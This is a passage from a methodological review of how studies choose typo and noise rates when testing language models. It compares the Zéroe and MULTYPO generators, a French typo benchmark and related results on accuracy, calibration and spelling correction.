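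The number of typos can also differ from the number of words that contain one. MULTYPO picks words at random, with longer words more likely, and halves a word's chance of selection after each typo, so the same word can be picked again. At a 70 per cent typo rate, a 40-word prompt receives 28 typos. If all the words were equally long, these typos would fall on about 23 different words, or about 57 per cent of the prompt.

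### Zéroe, an early low-mid-high scale

Eger and Benz's benchmark, Zéroe, is an early example of the three-level scale. They set a probability *p* to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and call the results low, mid and high, though the same *p* can mean very different amounts of noise. They give no reason for these values.

For each text, the program goes through the words in random order and edits each with probability *p*, stopping once it has edited a share *p* of all the words or tried every word. The share edited can fall short of *p* but never exceed it, so the average is below *p*. In a ten-word sentence, the average rates are about 15, 44 and 75 per cent instead of 20, 50 and 80. The gap shrinks as texts get longer, and for 100 words the low level averages about 18 per cent.

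Some operators need a second number, the chance of an edit at each letter of a chosen word. Eger and Benz set it equal to *p* "for simplicity". An operator that replaces letters one by one, such as the look-alike operator, then changes about *p* × *p* of all characters, because both the word and the letter must be selected. This comes to about 4, 25 and 64 per cent at *p* = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The high level therefore changes sixteen times as many characters as the low one, even though the values of *p* are evenly spaced.

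Other operators scale differently with *p*. Truncation, for example, always removes only the last letter of a chosen word, so it deletes about 4, 10 and 16 per cent of the characters in five-letter words at the low, medium and high levels. It changes as many characters as the look-alike operator at the low level, but only a quarter as many at the high level. At the low level, about a third of the five-letter words chosen for look-alikes stay unchanged because none of their letters is selected (0.8^5 is about 0.33). Eger and Benz warn that their attacks are not directly comparable at the same *p*.

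They tested RoBERTa, trained separately for three tasks. One was to label each word with its part of speech, and another was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On clean text the model scored about 97 per cent on the first task and 90.41 per cent on the second. Guessing would score about 16 and 33 per cent.

| Operator | Inference: low, mid, high | Parts of speech: low, mid, high |
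|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 53.07, 35.26, 34.37 | 80.52, 48.14, 22.44 |
| Inserted symbols | 75.97, 52.25, 34.70 | 81.42, 46.91, 18.15 |
| Full shuffle | 70.35, 45.70, 38.35 | 82.14, 58.14, 40.47 |
| Vowel removal | 72.24, 51.62, 41.00 | 85.24, 61.50, 44.69 |
| Keyboard slips | 76.93, 60.21, 44.16 | 85.06, 62.41, 40.99 |
| Inner shuffle | 67.70, 53.35, 51.55 | 85.96, 70.53, 67.95 |
| Misspellings collected from people | 78.43, 65.60, 56.31 | 85.34, 65.36, 50.06 |
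| Merged words | 86.08, 77.53, 69.14 | not tested |
| Truncation | 79.83, 72.87, 72.02 | 88.57, 77.40, 75.11 |
| Sound-alike spelling | 87.40, 84.75, 82.80 | 90.62, 89.09, 88.95 |

Every operator did more harm at each higher level, but the same level did very different amounts of harm depending on the operator. On inference, the model scored 53.07 per cent with look-alike characters at the low level, which was worse than its high-level scores with truncation (72.02) and human misspellings (56.31). Look-alikes brought the model close to guessing at the mid level, so its score could hardly fall further at the high level. The pattern was the same on the third task, finding toxic comments, which is scored by the area under a curve, where 0.5 is chance. Look-alikes lowered that score from 0.93 to 0.86 at the low level, 0.64 at the mid level and 0.48 at the high level.

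The sound-alike operator, which appeared to do little harm, did not reach its nominal rate. It uses one network to turn a word into its pronunciation and another to turn the pronunciation back into letters, which often reproduces the original word. A further check discards replacements that sound too different. Eger and Benz suspect that the attack was weak because it changed few words. Its scores may therefore be poor evidence of how RoBERTa handles "fone" for "phone".

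### Possible grounds for a level

None of the eight studies in the first table gives a reason for its particular values where it defines them, but two give partial reasons. Yu and colleagues explain that their apostrophe rates are half the others because fewer French words contain an apostrophe that a writer could drop. This justifies the ratio between operators, but not the choice of 5 and 10 per cent. Moradi and Samwald argue that people can still understand a text with a few typos, which supports small counts but doesn't explain why the maximum is four.

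Researchers may choose many noise levels by convention. Round numbers such as 10 or 20 per cent are easy to remember, and reusing an earlier study's levels allows a new model's score to be compared with an old one's if the operator, the unit and the rounding rule are also the same. If any of those differ, the shared number makes the two tests look comparable when they aren't.

Eger and Benz space their levels 30 percentage points apart, as do Zhao and colleagues. But equal steps in the nominal rate need not cause equal increases in damage, as the 4, 25 and 64 per cent of characters show. Even spacing also puts most of the measurements at high rates. If people usually mistype fewer than one word in ten, a sweep at 10, 40 and 70 per cent has no level in the range that matters most to them. Doubling the rate at each step, as with 5, 10 and 20 per cent, gives more detail at the low end for the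 same number of runs.

Human readability is a good basis for an upper limit on noise. If noise keeps people from answering a question, a model's failure to answer it doesn't reveal a weakness relative to human readers. Eger and Benz chose most of their operators because psychological research or common practice suggests that people can read the results, but they report no test of whether people can read text with 64 per cent of its characters replaced. Moradi and Samwald tested readability on texts with one, two or three edits, but not at their fourth level. For the milder operators, they report a single average over those counts, so it isn't clear whether three edits were harder to read than one.

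Zhao and colleagues asked people whether typos looked natural, using equal numbers of sentences at their three noise levels. In English, people accepted an average of 10 out of 15 sentences as natural, compared with 4.79 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout. The published averages combine the levels, so they don't show whether a sentence at 70 per cent still looks like something a person would type. Yu and colleagues had two language models check every question at both levels for lost information or a changed answer. Three people then reviewed 236 of the 4,200 sets and replaced four. This is good evidence that editing 10 per cent of the words leaves the answers unchanged, but editing 20 per cent might too, so readability doesn't determine where "low" should be.

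Noise levels used to support claims about ordinary use are best based on observed error rates. An experimenter would measure how often people make each kind of error, then set the medium level near the rate in a typical message and the high level near the rate in an unusually careless one. The studies in the table take their kinds of error from human typing, but not their error rates. MULTYPO, for example, favours long words and the later letters of a word because research on typing found more errors there, but its three rates are not based on such research. An average rate would not be enough, because an average of 5 per cent could come from many people who make a few errors or from a few people who make a great many. Measured rates also differ by language, device and writer, which a later section covers.

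Experimenters who compare several operators may want each level to mean the same amount of damage. They can easily equalize edit distance by adjusting each operator's rate until all of them change the same number of characters. Eger and Benz plotted edit distance against performance, found a clear linear trend, and concluded that an attacker mainly needs to change many characters. But at their low level, look-alikes and truncation each change roughly 4 per cent of the characters, and the model scored 27 points lower on inference with look-alikes than with truncation. Eger and Benz partly attribute the strength of look-alikes to characters that RoBERTa does not know, which split words into many tokens and may push the end of a text beyond the length that the model can read. Edit distance is therefore a fair rough guide to damage over a wide range of noise levels, but a poor way to match two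 operators.

Setting the levels so that each type of noise preserves meaning equally well sounds more relevant, but a person or program has to judge how similar the meanings are. Programs usually compare vectors from a language model, and Benamar and colleagues found with French text that misspellings disturb those vectors. A program that relied on them would treat a harmless typo as a large change in meaning, and so would set the typo rate very low. The test would then be partly circular, because one model's trouble with typos would determine how many typos another model faces. Human judges avoid this problem, but they cost more and will accept many typos before they say the meaning has changed.

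A last option is to run a full sweep first, then set the low level where accuracy starts to fall and the high level just before it levels off, which avoids runs at rates where nothing changes. But these points depend on what the experimenter measures. In Chan and colleagues' tests of GPT-2, negative log-likelihood, where higher means worse prediction, rose from 3.92 on clean text to 6.10 at 5 per cent character noise and 7.21 at 30 per cent, then fell to 6.73 at 50 per cent. Yet the model's generated text kept moving further from what it wrote after clean input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.54, 0.88 and 0.93 at the same three noise rates. The likelihood is an average per token, and badly damaged text may split into short pieces that are individually easier to predict, which would explain the fall without any recovery by the model.

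The bend also depends on the model. At the high level, inserted symbols lowered the inference score of Eger and Benz's ordinary RoBERTa by 56 points. After they trained it on text with such symbols, it scored 88.29 on clean text and 80.76 at the same level, a drop of less than 8 points. If each model had its own levels, "medium" would mean more noise for the more robust model, and the two models' scores would not be comparable. Experimenters can still use the bend found on a few pilot models to choose levels, as long as they then apply the same levels to every model.

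A good set of levels may need more than one of these grounds, since each serves a different purpose. Error rates can guide the choice of levels when the claim is about ordinary use, readability can limit the highest level, and a pilot sweep can show whether the levels are far enough apart to produce measurable differences.

### Nested levels, protected strings and repeated seeds

Even well-chosen rates give misleading results if each level damages different words. Suppose a 40-word question contains one word the model needs, and a program edits 2 random words at the low level and a new random selection of 8 at the high level. In 80 per cent of the cases where the low level damages the vital word, the high level leaves it intact. The model would then fail with two typos and succeed with eight by chance.

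The noise levels in Yu and colleagues' benchmark are nested, so the high version keeps every edit of the low version and adds at least one more edited word. In their apostrophe example, "d'un" and "l'étui" become "dun" and "l'étui" in the low version, and "dun" and "létui" in the high version. If a model's output is deterministic and its answer changes between the two versions, the extra edits must have caused the change.

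Nested levels, in which each level keeps the edits of the level below and adds more, are easy to build. For a word rate, the program puts the editable words in random order once, fixes the edit for each, and applies the first two, four or eight edits. For a character rate, it gives each letter a random number between 0 and 1 and edits the letters whose number is below the rate, so raising the rate can only add edits. Because the levels share edits, an unlucky draw affects all of them and their errors don't cancel, so the experimenter needs more repeats to estimate the average score across levels than with independently drawn levels.

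Protecting some strings from noise affects how much noise a prompt actually receives, as well as whether its answer stays valid. Yu and colleagues protect numbers, the markers that structure a task, and the target word in questions about word meaning. Zhao and colleagues protect numbers written as digits or as words. They concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, but they want to measure the effect of typos without changing the quantities in a problem. Zhu and colleagues (2026) allow edits to numbers, and a later section covers how much of the damage comes from edited numbers.

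MULTYPO skips any word that contains a protected string, so protecting "ten" also protects "often" and "attention". Protection also concentrates the noise on the remaining words. If half the words in a prompt are protected, editing 10 per cent of all words means editing 20 per cent of the editable ones. Researchers should therefore state whether their noise rate is a percentage of all words or only of the editable ones.

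Repeating a test with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on which words the noise changes. Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments with three seeds, each with 1,000 questions per dataset, and found standard deviations typically below one percentage point. Each seed changed both the sample of questions and the edits, so the standard deviations reflect both sources of chance without separating them. They also describe only averages, and a model's overall accuracy can stay nearly constant from seed to seed while its answers to individual questions change a great deal.

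### Three levels for a 40-word prompt

The following prompt has exactly 40 words, counting the two numbers, and its answer is 120:

"A nurse works at a small clinic near the harbour. She rests on Sunday and Monday but works every other day of the week. If each working day lasts 8 hours, how many hours does she work in 3 weeks?"

Suppose an experimenter wants to test how a model handles swapped letters. The program swaps two neighbouring inner letters in each chosen word, once per word. It skips the numbers and any word of fewer than four letters, which has no two inner letters to swap. That leaves 22 words. It also skips "week", because swapping the two inner letters would count as an edit but change nothing, so the program can edit 21 words.

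Two, four and eight edited words make reasonable levels:

| Level | Words edited | Share of all words | Share of editable words | Words added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5% | 10% | habrour, wroks |
| Medium | 4 | 10% | 19% | Sudnay, mnay |
| High | 8 | 20% | 38% | clniic, ohter, latss, huors |

The count is fixed because independent draws at 5 per cent would leave about one copy in eight clean. Each level doubles the one before, which keeps two of the three at the low end. The rates also match three of the four that Zhu and colleagues use for a very similar operator, so convention has a practical use here. With all eight edits the prompt reads:

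"A nurse works at a small clniic near the habrour. She rests on Sudnay and Monday but wroks every ohter day of the week. If each working day latss 8 hours, how mnay huors does she work in 3 weeks?"

Most readers will probably still get 120, but the experimenter should check by giving the high version of this and other prompts to people who haven't seen the originals. If they make clearly more mistakes than on clean prompts, eight edits is too many. If a model's accuracy hardly changes at any level, it is better to add a fourth level of 16 words and keep the first three, so that earlier results remain comparable. If the aim is to predict errors in a particular product, the rates should come from messages its users have typed.

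One random order of the words is not enough to judge this prompt. At the low level, any given editable word has a 2 in 21 chance of being chosen, so a test with five seeds has only a 39 per cent chance of including it at least once. At the high level the chance is 91 per cent. If the model fails only when "rests" is misspelled, a test with five seeds will usually miss the problem at the low level and find it at the high one. An experimenter who cares about this prompt could skip the random draws at the low level and test each of the 21 words in turn.

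## Experiments that raise the rate of typing errors

Two recent studies measured how accuracy changes as realistic keyboard slips become more frequent. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models in up to twelve languages at typo rates of 10, 40 and 70 per cent. Yu and colleagues tested six models in French at 5 and 10 per cent. Zhao and colleagues write that even minor noise "largely impairs" performance, but most models in the French study lost only one or two points. Both studies tested a 10 per cent rate, so their results at that rate can be compared to see how far they disagree.

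### How MULTYPO makes a typo

MULTYPO, the program that Zhao and colleagues wrote, adds one typo at a time until it reaches the number that the typo rate requires:

1. It picks a word, with a chance proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. The program skips one-letter words as well as protected ones.
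2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between. In "nurse", the chances are 17 per cent for "u", 22 for "r", 28 for "s" and 33 for "e".
3. It picks one of four operators. Insertion has a probability of 15.25 per cent, and replacement, deletion and transposition have 28.25 per cent each.
4. It applies the operator and checks the result. If the word has not changed, the program tries another operator. The check also stops a later typo from undoing an earlier one.

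The keyboard layout of each language limits which typos MULTYPO can produce. Replacement and insertion use only the keys directly to the left and right, so the "r" in "nurse" can become "e" or "t". Transposition swaps two letters only if different hands type them, because such swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. On an English keyboard, MULTYPO can turn "nurse" into "nruse", since the right hand types "u" and the left hand types "r", but not into "nusre", since the left hand types both "r" and "s".

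MULTYPO's rules assume ten-finger typing on a physical keyboard. Zhao and colleagues point out that touchscreen errors follow other patterns and that automatic correction changes them further. MULTYPO therefore models only one way of typing, while many messages to chatbots come from phones.

### Whether the typos look natural

In the comparison described earlier, people judged 10 of MULTYPO's 15 English sentences natural, about twice as many as from a simpler program that uses the same four operators but ignores the keyboard layout. At least 15 people took part for each language. The simpler program scored higher only in Arabic (6.6 sentences against 6.0), and that difference was not statistically significant.

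According to the paper's text, people judged seven languages and MULTYPO had a significant advantage in six, but the tables give scores and participants for twelve languages, with a significant advantage in eleven. The five additional languages are Armenian, Bengali, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil. Zhao and colleagues may have added them later without updating the text. The results for Georgian, Bengali and Armenian are weaker evidence because nine of the 15 judges for Georgian, and eight of the 15 for each of the other two, were not fluent speakers. All 28 judges for English were native or near-native speakers.

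The instructions probably helped MULTYPO because they came close to describing how it works. They told participants that natural typos are ones people might make on a physical keyboard, and gave the influence of neighbouring keys as an example. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly agreed with the human judges, but it received the same instructions, so its agreement adds little evidence. People also found the sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, so the English average of 10 out of 15 overstates how natural the sentences seemed at the 70 per cent setting and understates it at the 10 per cent setting.

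### The sweep over eighteen models

The 18 models come from three freely available families: Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI). Each family contributes three sizes, from about 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each size comes in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which its developers trained further to follow requests. Every prompt included three solved examples. The typos affected the examples and the question but not the task instruction.

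Scores fell as the error rate rose, but the size of the drop varied widely between tasks. On XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's score hardly changed at 10 per cent. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer options, it fell from just over 50 to about 45. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, it fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at the 70 per cent setting.

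Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do most harm when a model has to reason in several steps. However, the mathematics problems also require the model to write out a solution within 200 tokens, whereas XNLI needs only a label. If typos make the solutions longer, for example because the model first restates the question, some of the lost points may come from solutions that the limit cut off. On harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, three Qwen models also mostly did worse as the typo rate rose. This test had only 60 problems per language, so one answer is worth 1.7 points and small differences mean little.

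The effect of model size depends on how one measures the drop. Zhao and colleagues report relative drops, from which the drop in points follows:

| Model family and size | Score at 10% typos | Relative drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, small | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma, medium | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma, large | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen, small | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen, medium | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
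| Qwen, large | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The large and small Gemma models lost about the same number of points, so the large model's much smaller relative drop comes almost entirely from its higher clean score. The small models may also have had less room to fall, since a model that is close to guessing on multiple-choice tasks cannot drop much further. These figures therefore show that larger models still score higher when typos appear, but don't show that they resist typos better.

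Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on clean text but often lost at least as many points. For example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 on the mathematics problems at the 40 per cent setting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning improves performance but not robustness, which seems fair, although here too a model that starts higher has more points to lose. Varying the number of solved examples in the prompt from zero to five barely changed the drop.

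Languages differed as well. The table gives the relative drop at 10 per cent, in per cent, and a minus sign means that the score rose:

| Family | English | German | French | Greek | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| OLMo | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 15.8 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

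Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages, but Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. The averages also cover different tasks. The Greek average leaves out mathematics, the most sensitive task, while the Bengali one includes mathematics and leaves out XNLI, the least sensitive. Hindi and English are easier to compare because both cover all five tasks, and the performance of all three model families fell clearly more in Hindi. Typos in the source text also did less harm to translations from English into another language than to translations from that language into English.

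### Realistic and layout-blind typos

Zhao and colleagues also found that models cope better with MULTYPO's typos than with those of the simpler, layout-blind program. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, the difference was significant at every rate on Belebele and on mathematics, but at no rate on XNLI. A second experiment used Gemma-3-4B in English, German, French and Hindi and added a third source of errors, WikiTypos, which takes them from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. The scores on two of the five tasks show the range of results:

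| Source of typos | Mathematics: 10%, 40%, 70% | XNLI: 10%, 40%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Layout-blind program | 46.9, 26.0, 12.0 | 56.3, 48.8, 40.7 |
| Wikipedia corrections | 53.3, 36.2, 16.4 | 57.7, 50.2, 38.8 |
| MULTYPO | 53.8, 42.7, 38.8 | 55.8, 49.3, 43.2 |

In Zhao and colleagues' scores, MULTYPO did the least harm in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, although they write that its effect falls between those of the other two.

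They suggest that models have already seen realistic typos in their training text. The Wikipedia errors are a problem for this explanation. People made these errors, so they should be at least as familiar as MULTYPO's imitations, yet at a rate of 70 per cent they cut the mathematics score to 16.4. One reason may be that WikiTypos sometimes replaces a word with one that has a different meaning, which can change the problem itself.

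Different handling of numbers could explain part of the gap between the two programs. MULTYPO leaves numbers unchanged, but it is unclear from the layout-blind program's description whether that program does too. If it edits numbers, it would change the correct answers to many mathematics problems but have little effect on XNLI, which would fit the large gap on mathematics and the small one on XNLI. Running both programs with the same protected words would show how much of the gap comes from the keyboard layout.

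### The French benchmark

The French study covers a much narrower range of noise, with tighter control over each edit. Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of edit: dropped apostrophes, dropped accents and keyboard slips. For each kind, they took 200 questions from each of seven datasets, which gave 4,200 sets, each with an original, a low-noise and a high-noise version. The tasks are rating product reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, choosing a plausible continuation, mathematics, choosing the more moral action, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All are multiple-choice, with two to five options.

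A keyboard slip replaces one letter, never the first, in a word of at least four letters with a neighbour on the French AZERTY keyboard. The program rejects a slip if it produces another common French word, which removes most errors like the one that turned "rests" into "tests". The human audit covered 236 sets, of which 210 were a random sample and 26 were sets for which a screening model had reported a problem or returned no valid judgement. Before discussing the guidelines, the three reviewers gave the same verdict on 98 per cent of the edited versions in the random sample.

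Yu and colleagues used 840 sets to adjust the models' probabilities and tested on the other 3,360. The table shows the loss in accuracy in points. The columns for keyboard slips show averages of the published results for the seven tasks, which have 1,120 questions in all.

| Model | All edits, high level | Keyboard slips, 5% | Keyboard slips, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
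| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Averaged over all edits, the high noise level lowered scores by 0.63 to 1.79 points. Keyboard slips alone lowered them by 0.89 to 4.02 points, more than the other two kinds of edit in every model. The overall loss is smaller because the average includes missing apostrophes and accents, which lowered scores only slightly. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the overall losses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were statistically significant.

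Doubling the rate of keyboard slips from 5 to 10 per cent roughly doubled the average loss, from 1.2 to 2.4 points. Only Gemma-3-27B lost less at the higher rate. The difference is six answers out of 1,120, so it may well be chance. It could also be real for those questions, because an extra typo can change a model's answer back to the right one.

Many answers changed even though overall accuracy fell only slightly. At the high level, Gemma-3-27B went from right to wrong on 2.68 per cent of the questions and from wrong to right on 2.05 per cent. Its accuracy therefore fell by 0.63 points, but 4.7 per cent of its answers flipped. For Gemma-3-4B, accuracy fell by 1.3 points and 9.3 per cent of answers flipped.

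Most of the answers that changed from right to wrong were ones on which the model had been nearly undecided. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers by the gap in probability between its first and second choices on the clean question. The quarter with the smallest gaps accounted for 63 to 94 per cent of these changes. A developer could use that gap to find the answers that a typo is most likely to change.

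Another experiment deleted the edited words to test whether misspelled words still help the model. On average they did, since the correct option had a larger lead over the other options with the misspelled words than without them. On questions where misspelling had turned a right answer wrong, the two smaller Gemma models did better without the words, perhaps because the misspellings had pushed them toward wrong answers. But these questions were chosen because the misspelled version failed, which favours the deleted version, so the selection may explain part of that result.

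### Measuring the model's probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so it doesn't change when a typo makes the model less sure of a correct answer. Yu and colleagues therefore use two scores that depend on the probabilities the model gives the options. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Negative log-likelihood, applied here to the answer rather than a whole text, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct option. Lower is better for both.

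Suppose a question has four options and the first is correct:

| Version | Probabilities | Answer | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | right | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One typo | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | right | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Two typos | 0.35, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 | wrong | 0.65 | 1.05 |

The first typo leaves accuracy unchanged but makes both scores clearly worse. In a large test, such losses of confidence can add up even when few answers change. Negative log-likelihood also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is 4.6 when the correct option has a probability of 1 per cent, and it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 2.

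Both scores worsened with each step in noise for all six models. The high noise level lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only 0.68 points, but it lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 1.53 points. The model's negative log-likelihood rose by 0.024, compared with 0.018 for Qwen3-14B, even though Qwen3-14B lost nearly twice as much accuracy. A larger model can therefore lose less accuracy than a smaller one and still lose as much certainty. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Gemma, because none of the changes in the Gemma models' scores was significant after correction.

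### Calibration and restored spelling

A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80 per cent. Yu and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bands of confidence. This error showed no steady trend as noise increased, but the gap within individual bands did change. When Qwen3-14B was about 46 per cent confident, it was right on 51 per cent of the clean questions and 34 per cent of the high-noise ones.

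Yu and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's score for each option by a fixed number before turning the scores into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident but keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. They chose the number for each model using only clean questions, then applied it to the noisy ones. Gemma-3-27B's calibration error at the high noise level fell from 16.6 to 3.1 points, and the other five models improved too.

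This correction works on noisy text mainly because the models had the same fault on clean text. Gemma-3-27B's error was 16.4 points without any edits, and the best number to divide by was almost the same for clean and noisy questions (2.38 and 2.37). A developer can therefore calibrate a model without collecting misspelled text, at least for noise this light, but the correction does not fix any answers that typos made wrong.

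Yu and colleagues corrected the questions with LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, accepting suggestions that restored an apostrophe or an accent or replaced one letter with its keyboard neighbour. At the high error level, this raised accuracy by 0.21 to 0.92 points. Qwen3-8B regained about half of the accuracy it had lost, as the correction fixed 83 answers and made 52 others wrong. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed. Combining the checker with temperature scaling gave the best Brier score and negative log-likelihood for every model at both error levels.

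The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the rules for accepting a suggestion match the rules used to create the errors. Real messages may contain dropped letters or merged words that these rules would leave uncorrected. For several models, the gain is also within the margin of error.

### Where the two studies meet

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the studies agree more closely than their summaries suggest. In the French results of Zhao and colleagues, averaged over all their tasks, Gemma fell by 1.5 points (from 53.6 to 52.1), Qwen by 1.8 (from 54.8 to 53.0) and OLMo by 2.9 (from 46.3 to 43.4). The keyboard slips of Yu and colleagues lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points, and by 2.4 on average. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing an average over many languages with French alone, and from pooling keyboard slips with milder edits.

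The agreement could still be partly luck, because the set-ups differ in ways that might cancel out:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of typo | replacement, insertion, deletion, transposition | replacement |
| Tasks | choice of an option, written mathematics, translation | choice of an option |
| Answer | the model writes it | the option with the highest probability |
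| Solved examples | three, with typos | none |
| Model size | 1 to 13 billion parameters | 4 to 32 billion parameters |

Whether the model writes out its answer probably matters most. A model that does so can misread a word early in a solution and carry the mistake through, or write something that contains no usable answer. Neither can happen when the experimenter only compares the probabilities of the options. The solved examples probably matter little, because Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same drop with and without them.

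Results on Belebele, which both studies use, show that the model matters too. In French, keyboard slips at a rate of 10 per cent lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Gemma-3-4B's by 7.5 points. Gemma's loss is even larger than the roughly five points that Qwen lost in the multilingual average. With 160 questions, the two losses amount to two answers and twelve, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving the same models the same French questions, making typos with both programs and scoring the answers both ways.

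### What the 40 and 70 per cent settings add

When the rate of MULTYPO's typos rose from 10 to 40 per cent, Gemma-3-4B lost 11.1 points on mathematics, but it lost only 3.9 more when the rate rose from 40 to 70 per cent. The losses on Belebele were similar, at 11.7 and 3.1 points. On XNLI the decline was almost even, at 6.5 and 6.1 points.

The flattening is partly due to the generator, which can pick the same word more than once, so the number of damaged words rises more slowly than the stated rate. In the earlier example of 40 equally long words, the 40 per cent setting damages about 14 words and the 70 per cent setting about 23. Guessing also limits how far a score can fall. At 70 per cent, the model scored 31 on a set of four-option exam questions, where guessing gives 25.

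Such curves make it risky to infer the effect of light noise from heavy noise. Where a curve flattens, dividing the loss at 70 per cent by seven gives too small a loss for 10 per cent. The effect of noise at 5 or 10 per cent therefore has to be measured directly. The high settings are useful for separating models that look alike under light noise and for showing how much damaged text a model can still use. People found sentences at those rates less natural, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary typing.

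Other studies have tested more low error rates. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) uses MULTYPO at 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent to compare BERT with models that read text as an image. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, used five rates from 5 to 25 per cent on 35,030 Korean exam questions. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong key can produce a different valid syllable or leave loose letters. Accuracy fell at every step in all four of their main models, by up to 10 points for one with 7.8 billion parameters. But the rate is per syllable, so at 25 per cent a three-syllable word has about a 58 per cent chance of damage. Removing spaces did almost no harm. Repeating the whole test with new random edits changed average accuracy by at most 0.07 points, so the steady decline is unlikely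 to be due to chance.

*LANTERN* reports that as typos increase, accuracy falls steadily on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but shows no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It attributes this to the difficulty of the questions outweighing the effect of the typos. If the models were mostly guessing on GPQA, typos could not have lowered their scores much, so the lack of a trend would not be a sign of robustness.

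Studies that test a single setting can't show how the effect changes as the error rate rises, but they help to check its size. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), neighbouring-key slips lowered the average score of five open models by 1.4 to 4.2 points on six benchmarks, though the margin of error included zero on three of them. These drops are close to the French results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) applied a 10 per cent setting to eleven models. People usually type Japanese in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese script, so swapping two letters in "sanka" (participation) can yield a meaningless string. Swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered accuracy, while wrongly chosen words with the same sound had a limited effect. The program could make the wrong-word errors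 only for words on a prepared list, so it may have changed few words.

### Current frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller and weaker than the leading commercial systems. A brief search in October 2026 found no test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 across a range of typo rates, though one may exist. The closest is an additional experiment by Lee and Lee with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. In both, errors inside syllables again lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did. Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found losses with GPT-5.4, but they tested only one error rate and used 100 questions per task.

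Given these results, typos probably still reduce the accuracy of models with more than 32 billion parameters. The results don't show how much accuracy the newest models lose at error rates of 5 or 10 per cent, and the smaller models are a poor basis for an estimate, since even the losses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B differed by a factor of more than four.

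## Experiments that change words, instructions and sentence structure

A reader or a program can usually tell what word a misspelling was meant to be, but often can't recover the original from a replaced word or a rewritten sentence. Experiments that change words or sentences therefore have to show both that the model's answer got worse and that the question kept its meaning.

### Word edits in older models

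Moradi and Samwald applied their operators to models from 2018 and 2019, with at most one, two, three or four edits per text. The table gives the drop in points, averaged over their four models and five tasks:

| Maximum edits per text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 12.8 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 9.8 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 |

If every edit had the same independent chance of making an answer wrong, four character edits would have lowered scores by about 40 points. Apparently, the answers for some texts become wrong after one edit, while those for others stay right after several. Four is also a maximum, so short texts may have received fewer edits.

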